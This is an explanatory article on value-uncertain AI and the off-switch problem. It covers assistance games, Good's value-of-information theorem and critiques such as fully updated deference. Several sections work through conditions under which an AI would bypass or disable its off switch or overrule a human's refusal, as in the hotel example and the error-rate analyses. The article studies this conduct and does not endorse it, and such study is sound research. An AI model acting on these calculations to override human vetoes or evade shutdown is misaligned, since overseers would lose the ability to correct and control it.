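# How an agent uncertain about human values would learn them: deferring to correction or studying people by other means

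## The off-switch argument and its assumption about information

AI alignment is the study of how to make machines do what people actually want. One proposal is to build a machine that serves human values but does not know in advance what they are, so it has to learn them as it works. This design raises the question of whether the machine would obey people. Suppose a software assistant is about to book a hotel for its owner and cannot tell whether she would think the room worth the price. If she says "stop", the assistant can obey and also learn something about her. But it could instead look through her old bookings, ask her indirect questions about money or, if it were a far more powerful machine, examine her brain, and then decide for itself whether to book the room. It might learn just as much that way, but she would no longer make the final decision.

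The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual way of building AI systems, in which designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He considers it unworkable outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Switching the robot off would stop this, but a machine with a fixed objective usually cannot achieve it once it is off ("you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Russell puts it), so it has a reason to keep people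 away from the switch.

Russell's alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at the start what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. That behaviour includes a command to stop and everything in the owner's booking history.

In decision theory, the utility of an outcome is a number for how much a person wants it, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might produce, each weighted by its probability. A value-uncertain agent tries to maximise a human's utility but has only a probability distribution over what that utility is. Its prior is the distribution it holds before it sees any evidence. Such an agent practises deference when it lets a human decide whether it acts or stops, and abides by the decision. It practises independent learning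 when it gathers evidence about the human's values but decides for itself what to do afterwards. The two overlap, since a human's verdict is also evidence. As Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, they differ in the options left open to the agent, because an agent that defers cannot go ahead after the human says no.

### Assistance games

The formal model behind the proposal is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has two players, a human and a robot, and a reward function with a parameter, θ, that represents what the human cares about. θ and the initial state of the world are set at random at the start. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probabilities from which it was drawn. At every step, both players observe the state of the world, each choose an action, receive the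 same reward, and see what the other did.

The robot and the human share a reward set by the human's standard, so the robot gains from learning about θ. The human gains from teaching it, because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them. Nobody has to program either motive separately. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, a machine watches a person act and infers what reward she is pursuing, and the method assumes that she behaves as though nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she may do a task slowly or explain it aloud because the robot is there.

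Russell treats "CIRL" and "assistance game" as older and newer names for one framework, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author, told Filan (2021) in an interview that he regards CIRL as the simplest member of a wider family. He described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool. He did not think that building existing systems this way would by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, since the methods of the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty a truly advanced system would need to.

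### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced the assistance game to a single round to find out when a machine would leave its off switch alone. The machine is considering one action, a, whose utility to the human is U. The human knows U, at least well enough to act on it, while the machine has only a prior over U.

The machine moves first and has three choices. It can carry out a at once and bypass her, which covers disabling the switch and any other way of escaping oversight. It can switch itself off, an outcome to which the model gives a utility of zero. Or it can announce that it would like to do a and wait, in which case she either presses the switch or lets it proceed. Both players receive the same payoff:

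| The machine's move | She chooses "off" | She chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a and wait | 0 | U |
| Do a at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her choice makes a difference only in the top row. Without waiting, the machine's best expected payoff is E(U), the average of U under its prior, or zero if that average is negative. If the machine waits and she is rational, she lets a go ahead when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting yields U in the first case and zero in the second. That payoff is never lower than U or zero, so its average is at least as high as the expected payoff from acting or shutting down.

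This is the substance of the paper's Theorem 1, which has two parts. If the human is rational, proposing and waiting is never worse than the machine's best alternative. If, in addition, the prior gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the next best move:

Δ = min { P(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0), P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0) }

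The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the good the machine would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. When both are above zero, so is Δ. The argument holds even for a machine that is nearly certain action a is good, because she lets a happen if it is good and otherwise vetoes something the machine itself would count as a mistake.

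Neth retells an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), using a human called Alice and an assistant called Rob. Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Its prior over her utility from the booking is uniform from −40 to 60, so it treats every value in that range as equally likely. Booking has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range, and doing nothing has a utility of zero. If those were the only two options, Rob would book.

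Rob can instead propose the hotel and wait for Alice's answer. Sixty of the hundred points in the range lie above zero, so Rob expects Alice to approve with probability 0.6, and the average utility in those cases is 30. Alice refuses with probability 0.4, which gives a utility of zero. The expected utility of deferring is therefore 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 points more than booking outright, because Alice's veto avoids a 0.4 chance of a bad booking with an average loss of 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

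A more confident assistant gains less by deferring. Neth also considers a prior that runs from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more. If the whole range were above zero, the two options would be worth the same.

### Human error and machine doubt

The argument depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If a random event such as lightning replaced her and let the action through with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p × E(U). This value always lies between zero and E(U), so it never exceeds the larger of the two. In the first hotel case, replacing Alice with a fair coin would make waiting worth 5, half the value of booking.

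It matters too that the machine is unsure. A machine certain that U is positive gains nothing from waiting, and if it thinks she might press the switch by mistake, it does better to disable it. Between lightning and perfect judgement lie real people, and there the machine's doubt and the human's fallibility pull against each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the balance for a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

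Δ = σ² × E(π′) − |μ| × P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. π′ measures how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with U, and its average is a rough gauge of how rational she is. The first term grows as the machine becomes more uncertain, provided her decisions respond to U in the right direction. The second term grows when the machine strongly favors or opposes the action and she overrules it often. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child has little idea when to stop it, so putting a big red button within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

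In a version of the game where the machine gets a noisy reading of a customer's preference, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Making it more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to defer but eventually makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose among.

Even a machine that knew human values perfectly could have another reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that human and machine may know different facts about the world. A machine that knew exactly what Alice likes in a hotel, but not that this hotel had closed, would still benefit from her veto.

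### The switch as the only source of information

The remaining condition, implicit in the list of moves, is that the machine may act, stop or ask but cannot look for evidence anywhere else. Its prior already includes whatever it learned from conversation or observation before the game, and the human's use of the switch is the only new evidence it can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation in their conclusion. They write that if other sources exist, the machine may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide whether acting is better than shutting down.

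In the hotel example, Rob's expected utility rises from 10 to 18 because Rob finds out whether Alice's utility is positive or negative. Rob learns this from her answer, but it might also learn it from her credit card statements. If those settled the question, Rob could read them and reach the same 18 while still deciding on the booking itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, which holds regardless of where the information comes from.

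Supposing that the machine can learn nothing at all would not help either. As Russell notes, doubt that no evidence could resolve makes no difference to behaviour, since the machine can replace its range of possible objectives with their average and pursue that as a fixed objective. An assistant that could never learn more about Alice, even from her answers, would treat the hotel as worth 10 and book it. A value-uncertain agent differs from a machine with a fixed objective only because more evidence may arrive. In the off-switch game, that evidence can come only from the human's response, and the proof depends on the machine having no other source.

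The wider theory of assistance games gives the off switch no special status either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. For a robot following such a strategy, an instruction matters only through its effect on that belief, apart from any physical effect. They also describe a version of the game modelled on apprenticeship, in which the human and robot take turns during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone. In their example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and her choice gives the robot evidence about how she values them. The robot then chooses, without supervision, whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Its best choice is 90 paperclips if it estimates that they account for more than five ninths of her preference, 90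 staples if the estimate is below four ninths, and 50 of each if it is in between. Learning first and then acting alone is an ordinary solution to an assistance game, and it is harmless in this example.

Extra information does not by itself overturn the result. *The Off-Switch Game* already allows the human to tell the machine something about her utility before play starts, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) builds that step into the model. The machine estimates the human's utilities from what she communicates, then does nothing, acts or defers. If she is fully rational, the machine still never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But in this game the machine finishes learning before it chooses, so it never has to weigh waiting for her verdict against investigating, a choice that the conclusion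 of *The Off-Switch Game* leaves open. Russell writes that a robot uncertain about human preferences will "in general" defer to human control. Theorem 1 establishes this for one decision and one channel of evidence, and the general claim needs an argument about the other channels.

Critics have raised this point under the name "fully updated deference". According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a machine that can learn its true objective by observing people does better to avoid shutdown, learn all it can and then pursue what it has learned, when it no longer has any reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as the reply of Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

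The objection might be tolerable if the machine were sure to end up with the right values, but an error in its prior could lead it to the wrong ones, with nobody left able to stop it. So it matters whether anything would keep the machine preferring to learn by deference. It might prefer deference because studying people by other means takes time and resources and may do harm, while asking can take little effort. Designers might also add a side-effect penalty, a term subtracted from the machine's reward for changing the world more than its task requires, in the hope that disabling a switch would count as such a change. Finally, some facts about what people value may be out of the machine's reach, or its designers may keep them there, so that it still learns something from a human's decision that it could not have found out alone.

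## Deferring compared with learning first and deciding alone

When Rob proposes the hotel and waits, Rob learns Alice's answer but also gives up the option of booking if she refuses. The off-switch game does not separate these two effects, so the proof that waiting helps when the human is rational does not show which one produces the benefit. For an agent that trusts its own reasoning, all of the benefit comes from the answer, and giving up the choice is at best harmless.

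### Good's theorem

Decision theorists usually credit the proof that information is worth having to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) lists earlier versions, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good wanted to explain why a bettor who can correctly work out a horse's chances from either one fact about the race or fifty should prefer to use the fifty, and he answered that she can expect to bet better with them.

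Suppose an agent must choose one option f from a fixed list, and can first make an observation with several possible results e. Let E(f) be the expected utility of f on what the agent knows now, and E(f | e) its expected utility once the agent has seen e. Good proved that

Σ P(e) × max E(f | e) ≥ max E(f)

The sum runs over the possible results, and each maximum runs over the options. The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, the right side is the value of choosing now, and the difference between them is the value of information.

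The proof starts with the option that looks best now, f*. The agent can still choose f* after seeing any result e, so the best option at that point is worth at least E(f* | e). Averaging E(f* | e) over the results, weighted by their probabilities, gives E(f*), which is the right side. The two sides are equal only if some option is best whatever the result. In the original hotel case, the left side is 18 and the right side is 10.

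The theorem has several assumptions. Looking must change the agent's beliefs and nothing else. The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must maximise expected utility, with one precise probability for each possibility. It must also be certain that it will conditionalise on the evidence (replace each old probability with its old probability given the evidence) and then choose the best option. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add that the agent's choice must not affect how likely the various states of the world are, and that the guarantee can fail when other people react to the agent's learning. That could happen if Alice found Rob in her files and began hiding things from it.

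### Keeping the choice after hearing the verdict

Good's theorem assumes the list of options stays fixed, but deferring shortens the list, because Rob can no longer book once Alice refuses. The theorem therefore gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, but justifying obedience to her takes a further argument.

Compare two machines that hear the same answer, one of which has to follow it while the other may do as it likes. As before, U is Alice's utility from the booking and not booking is worth zero. Their expected payoffs are:

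Bound: P(yes) × E(U | yes)

Free: P(yes) × max{E(U | yes), 0} + P(no) × max{E(U | no), 0}

The free machine does at least as well as the deferring one after either a "yes" or a "no", so it never does worse overall. Their payoffs are equal if the free machine would have obeyed anyway, because it judges the booking worthwhile after an approval and a mistake after a refusal. It would always obey a perfectly rational Alice, so the original game shows no difference between the two machines. If Alice can make mistakes, the free machine does better whenever it would still expect the booking to be good for her after she refused.

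Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) similarly showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always perform better than one that follows her literal orders. They still suggested that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

All of this uses the machine's own probabilities, which Alice may not share. Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument does not work for someone deciding whether another person should learn more before choosing. Alice is in that position with Rob. She can agree that Rob expects to do better by reading her bank statements and deciding alone, but still expect to be worse off because she thinks Rob will misread them.

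### When the human's answer may mislead

Neth bases his main objection to the off-switch argument on this difference between listening and obeying. In his example, the confident Rob, whose prior runs from −10 to 90, gains only half a point by deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice (40.5 instead of 40). Now suppose Alice's signal has a small probability ε of being wrong, so that she refuses a hotel she would like or approves one she wouldn't.

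Rob thinks there is a 0.9 chance that she would like the hotel, with an average utility of 45, and a 0.1 chance that she would dislike it, with an average of −5. Deferring now gets the good booking only when she approves it correctly, and gets the bad one when she approves it by mistake:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Beyond that point Rob does better to book without asking.

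| Chance that Alice's signal is wrong | Book at once | Defer | Listen, then choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.68 | 40 |
| 5% | 40 | 38.45 | 40 |

If Alice errs 2% of the time and Rob is free to choose, he listens to her answer and books the hotel regardless. He does this even when he thinks her refusal is probably right, since by Bayes' theorem there is about an 84% chance that she dislikes a hotel she refuses. But she loses only 5 points on average from the booking if she dislikes the hotel, and gains 45 if she refused by mistake, so booking against her refusal has an expected utility of about 2.8. Rob still satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem and is willing to hear her answer.

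That 2.8 does not include any objection Alice has to Rob overruling her. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent which cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between following an order and evading it. It gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has found, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. If Alice's objection to being overruled were worth more than 2.8 points, and Rob knew this, Rob would obey her after all. Her displeasure would then be part of the utility Rob is trying to maximise, and it would protect her only when it outweighed the gain Rob expected from overruling her.

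Neth gives several reasons to expect misleading signals. A noisy channel may turn "yes" into "no", which engineers can perhaps fix. People also lie about what they want, deceive themselves, and sometimes send false signals strategically. Neth argues that a machine designed to assume that this never happens would understand human psychology too poorly to do well at many real tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, and that people probably wouldn't use it for anything critical.

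Another objection is that Rob is right not to defer. If Rob has good grounds for thinking that Alice will like the hotel, and she often misspeaks, a sensible assistant would book without asking. Neth accepts this for a Rob with a reasonable prior. But he objects that the off-switch argument was supposed to spare designers from having to get the machine's values exactly right, and they now have to get its prior right. Specifying a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying a correct reward function. A machine with a badly chosen prior would refuse to defer just as confidently, and Neth finds it "cold comfort" that it would still want to hear people's views.

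Neth also considers the reply that such failures would be rare. He answers that even one could be serious if it were irreversible, and borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine confident that people would accept this, and slightly doubtful about its ability to read them, might go ahead without asking. He also sees no grounds for thinking that failures would be rare, since people mislead each other about their preferences all the time. Neth concludes that anyone who wants a proof of deference faces a dilemma. A guarantee based on strong assumptions about the machine may not cover real machines, and weakening the assumptions to cover more machines leaves very little guaranteed.

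### How reliable the human has to be

The 1.2% figure comes from one prior and one model of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the machine's best move for any prior and any pattern of human mistakes. It models a fallible human as someone who, with some probability, chooses the opposite of what is good for her. This covers every kind of mistake because she has only two options. That move depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the human's reliability in each of the two cases.

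Let G be the chance that the action is good times its average benefit, and L the chance that it is bad times its average harm. Let α be the probability that she refuses a good action and γ the probability that she approves a bad one. Acting at once beats waiting exactly when

α × G > (1 − γ) × L

The left side is the good her mistaken refusals would prevent, and the right side is the harm her correct refusals would prevent. The published theorem and its corollary contain subscript and sign errors; this form follows from the steps of the proof. Waiting must also be better than switching off, which is true when (1 − α) × G is greater than γ × L.

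If Alice is equally prone to both mistakes, Rob does better by acting than by deferring when her error rate exceeds L/(G + L). For the confident Rob, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, which gives Neth's 1.2%. For the original Rob, whose prior runs from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so deferring is better until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time. Neth says that he can build a similar example for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident, because the threshold shrinks along with L. With a prior from −1 to 99, the threshold is about one in ten thousand.

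The two kinds of mistake also affect deference very differently. In Neth's example, Rob would lose nothing by deferring to an Alice who approved every hotel, since proposing the hotel to her would be worth 40, the same as booking it. If she never approved a bad hotel but refused one good hotel in fifty, that would be enough to make Rob bypass her. A confident machine therefore has most reason to avoid an overcautious supervisor, which is probably the kind people would want in charge of a dangerous machine.

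Wängberg and colleagues were generalising Theorem 2 of *The Off-Switch Game*, which assumes a bell-curve prior with mean μ and variance σ². Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with a human who is "noisily rational", which means that she lets the action through with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to zero she almost never makes a mistake, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. Waiting is worth the average of U × π(U). For a bell curve, a standard identity shows that this average equals μ × E(π) + σ² × E(π′), where π′ is again the steepness of π. Subtracting the value of the machine's best alternative gives the formula for Δ quoted earlier. Waiting is therefore best when σ² × E(π′) is greater than |μ| × P(C), where P(C) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is never best if her approval becomes less likely, on average,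 as the action gets better for her.

A noisily rational human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, whereas Neth's Alice is as likely to misjudge a wonderful hotel as a mediocre one. If Alice instead follows the noisily rational rule and Rob has Neth's prior, she can be wrong in about 8% of cases before booking outright becomes the better choice, more than six times Neth's threshold of 1.2%. Wängberg and colleagues consider this rule and the bell-curve prior often unnatural, and several of Neth's sources of error (a garbled message, a strategic lie) do not become rarer as the stakes rise. But for ordinary slips of judgement, deferring remains the better choice at error rates above 1.2%.

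### Machines that would rather not know

Neth also argues that some machines might not value information. Good's theorem applies only to an agent that maximises expected utility, has precise probabilities and fully trusts its own updating, and real machines may fail any of these conditions. He thinks this weakens deference, because a machine that does not value learning about Alice has no incentive to ask her. Whether it weakens deference depends on who acts on her answer.

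If Alice is perfectly reliable and her verdict takes effect automatically, these departures change nothing. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and zero when it is negative, so it always turns out at least as well as both booking and doing nothing. That is enough reason for a machine to prefer deferring, without any theorem about information. Aversion to information can matter only if Alice might be wrong or if the machine has to decide for itself what to do with her answer.

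Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory, an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain this with a lottery of a hundred tickets. A safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. A risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. An agent that maximises expected utility and values money in proportion to its amount picks the risky option, because its expected payout is $1,090.

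A risk-weighted agent values an option by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function is the square, the risky option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent takes the safe $1,000. Suppose it could find out for free whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the agent will switch to the risky option, which now offers ten chances in eleven of $2,000. If it is not, both options pay the same. Finding out is therefore equivalent to taking the risky option, and the agent refuses to look because it foresees that it would switch.

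This is a case of learning and then choosing, so it counts against independent learning. The case for deference can also be stronger. With the same squared weighting, the confident Rob values booking at about 23.3 and deferring to a reliable Alice at 24.3. He would keep deferring until her error rate reached about 2%, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary Rob. Her veto prevents most of the worst outcomes, which come from booking a hotel she hates.

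Imprecise probabilities can make an agent more or less willing to defer. Such an agent holds a set of probability distributions because its evidence does not single one out, and a cautious version judges each option by the least favourable distribution in the set. If Rob is vague about what Alice likes and allows for either of the two hotel priors, booking has a worst-case value of 10 and deferring to a reliable Alice has a worst-case value of 18, a bigger gap than when Rob was confident. If Rob knows her tastes well but is vague about her reliability, allowing for any error rate up to 5%, deferring has a worst-case value of 38.45 against 40 for booking, so he books without deferring to her. London and Mohseni list imprecise probabilities among the known exceptions to Good's theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee the value of independent learning here either.

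An agent's doubt about its own updating counts most clearly against learning alone. Neth thinks any advanced machine should have some such doubt, because exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable, so real machines will at best approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction. His paper *Rational Aversion to Information* describes Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She should not bet. She may look at the first toss for free, but there is a chance ε that seeing it will make her commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second toss will go the other way. She would then bet and, by her current probabilities, lose 50 cents on average. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she should not look.

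Neth proves that any agent with some doubt of this kind will face a choice in which it should refuse free information, and that such doubt never makes information more valuable. Both results assume that the agent's lapses are unrelated to which option is best. He compares Ann to Odysseus, who knew that the Sirens' song would ruin his judgement. In the story, Odysseus can listen safely because his crew have tied him to the mast, and a binding veto could likewise make it safe for Rob to learn.

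Suppose Alice is perfectly reliable and the original Rob thinks there is a 10% chance that, if left free, it will argue itself out of her answer and book anyway. Deferring is worth 18, while listening and then choosing is worth 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 10 = 17.2, so Rob does better to defer. This reverses the earlier ranking of the free and bound machines, which assumed the free machine was competent. This is a real reason to defer, but only while the machine distrusts its own reasoning more than Alice's, and a machine that became much better at reasoning than she is would probably lose that distrust.

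### How little a veto tells the machine

The table of error rates also shows that being free to ignore Alice adds little by itself. At every error rate, the machine that listens and chooses freely does exactly as well as the better of booking and deferring. This holds whenever there is one action and one yes-or-no answer, unless she tends to say the opposite of what she wants or switching off is better than both. Independence helps substantially only if the machine can learn something that it could not learn from her veto.

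Rob has plenty to learn when more than one action is possible. Suppose he has found two hotels and can book only one, and Alice's utilities from them are independent and uniform from −40 to 60. Booking either without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob proposes one and drops the matter when she refuses, the expected utility is 18, as before. Alice refuses the first hotel with probability 0.4. If Rob can then propose the second, that proposal also has an expected utility of 18, so the total is 18 + 0.4 × 18 = 25.2.

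A machine that knew both utilities would book the better hotel, or neither if she disliked both. The better hotel is worth less than t only if both are, which has probability ((t + 40)/100)². Integrating the probability that the better hotel is worth more than t, from t = 0 to t = 60, gives an expected value of 60 − 31.2 = 28.8.

| What Rob finds out | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
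| Alice's verdict on one hotel | 18 |
| Her verdict on one, then on the other if she refuses | 25.2 |
| Her utility from both | 28.8 |

The last 3.6 points come from the 0.36 chance that she would like both hotels. Rob stops at the first one she approves, but the better of the two is worth 10 points more on average than the one Rob proposes first. The difference is much larger with ten hotels of the same kind. Proposing them in turn until she approves one is worth about 30 points, while knowing all ten utilities is worth about 51.

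*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture". Judging by these figures, a rival source of information need not be as accurate as Alice. In the two-hotel case, a machine that learned both utilities from her records would gain 10.8 points over a machine limited to a single veto, so it could make a fair number of mistakes and still do better.

The comparison assumes that Alice judges each proposal by itself. If she knew which hotel Rob would propose next, she could turn down one she liked to get one she liked better, and two vetoes would then be worth the full 28.8. More simply, Rob could show her both hotels and let her pick one or neither. He would receive the same 28.8, and she would still have made the decision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* similarly lets the human's message contain a whole set of preferences between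 options. Human control can therefore carry much more information than a veto does, as long as people can judge everything on the list. Alice can compare ten hotels but not ten thousand long, technical plans, and a machine would have the most to gain there from evidence about her values that let it rank the plans itself.

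## Watching, questioning and scanning people as sources of evidence

Evidence about Alice's values does not come with an interpretation attached. If Rob finds that she booked a cheap hotel last spring, she may have wanted to save money, or her employer may have refused to pay for anything better. To learn from the booking, Rob needs an observation model, a set of assumptions about how people's acts, words or brain states depend on their values. Bayes' theorem combines the model with Rob's prior:

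P(values | evidence) = P(evidence | values) × P(values) / P(evidence)

The observation model gives the first term on the right, the probability of this evidence if Alice held those values. Every way of studying her needs such a model, but its assumptions are quite different depending on whether the evidence is a booking, a tidy room, an email or the activity of a neuron.

### Past choices

Inverse reinforcement learning takes past choices as its evidence, and its usual observation model extends the noisily rational rule from two options to any number. If Q(a, θ) is how good option a is for someone with values θ, she chooses it with probability

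P(a | θ) = exp(Q(a, θ)/β) / Σ exp(Q(a′, θ)/β)

The sum runs over everything she could have chosen, and a larger β again means a more error-prone chooser.

Suppose Rob thinks Alice is equally likely to be thrifty, valuing a cheap hotel 20 points above an expensive one, or comfort-loving, valuing the expensive one 10 points above the cheap one. With β at 10, a thrifty Alice books the cheap hotel with probability 0.88 and a comfort-loving Alice with probability 0.27. One cheap booking in her records raises the probability that she is thrifty from 50% to 77%, and a second raises it to 91%. If Rob assumed she chose much more carelessly, with β at 100, the same two bookings would raise it only to 57%. If Rob knew that her employer had picked both hotels, the bookings would not raise it at all.

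A machine can seldom do this calculation exactly with a realistic number of possible values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exact answers exist only in a few special cases and proposes a way to approximate the answer.

Some choices remain ambiguous however rational the person is. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build a four-block structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants one of two shapes, either three blocks high or two. Her next block has to go at the side if she wants the lower shape, but it can equally well go on top or at the side if she wants the taller one.

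The person wants the lower shape, so she puts the block at the side. Someone who wanted the taller shape would have done the same half the time. A robot that initially gave the lower shape a probability of 1/4 raises it only to 0.4, so it completes the taller shape. If the robot's initial probability is below one third, no move she makes can prevent this, however rational the robot assumes she is.

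Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person picks her moves with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the taller shape would then put her block on top, where the robot couldn't misread it, so a block at the side must mean the lower shape. Rob can't interpret Alice's old hotel bookings this way, because she didn't make them to tell Rob anything. But Rob can reasonably read more into a refusal that she addresses to Rob.

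### A large test in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with around 10^400 possible goals. It is a version of the building game Minecraft, played on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block (counting empty air). A human and an assistant build a house, but only the human can see the plan. They share a score, which goes up by one point for each block either of them correctly places or removes and down by one for each mistake.

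The assistant has to infer the plan largely from the builder's actions. If she lays out the edge of a foundation, for example, the assistant can dig out the rest. The AssistanceZero algorithm adapts AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Its neural network estimates how likely each type of block is in each cell of the finished house and predicts what the builder will do next. During training, the algorithm uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves before it acts.

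Laidlaw and colleagues first compared it with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm that does not separate predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. They tested both with a simulated builder on houses that neither had seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
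| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, much as companies train language models. One learned to predict builders' actions, and the other also learned to copy an expert human assistant. With a more realistic simulated builder, these assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26.0% and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

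To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build, and they tried eight. Two of these assumed that builders pursue the reward, and one of the two approximates the noisily rational rule. Both predicted real players' actions badly, with prediction errors of 12.23 and 6.85, compared with 1.89 for the best model trained on recordings of five people playing. The team eventually used a mixture of imitation and planning, which had an error of 1.98. So the usual observation model described people poorly even when they were building toy houses with the plan in front of them, and training on a few recordings of real behaviour greatly reduced the error.

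The assistant also learned from corrections. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the builder broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. The game does not require the assistant to stop or comply when corrected. The assistant treats a correction as further evidence about the house, so it is learning independently, which works well in this setting.

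### Traces left in the world

A machine can learn from what people have done without watching them do it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room where Alice has walked around for weeks and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor, it can infer that she has probably been carefully avoiding the vase.

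The machine observes only the room as it is now, so its observation model has to cover the possible histories that could have led there:

P(present state | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

The sum runs over all histories that end in the present state, and Shah and colleagues assume that Alice was noisily rational throughout. Suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one crossing in ten, and that someone who did care never would. After 30 crossings, someone who didn't care would have only a 4% chance of leaving it intact. A robot that began with even odds and found the vase intact would be 96% sure that Alice cares about it. If the robot thought she had crossed only twice, it would be 55% sure.

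Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm in small grid worlds. In one room, the robot was told only to reach a door, and it walked around the vase. In another, it had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket near some trees and picked more. In a third, it was again told only to reach a door, but a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and it put in the remaining battery when the train needed it. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because that explained the missing battery almost as well.

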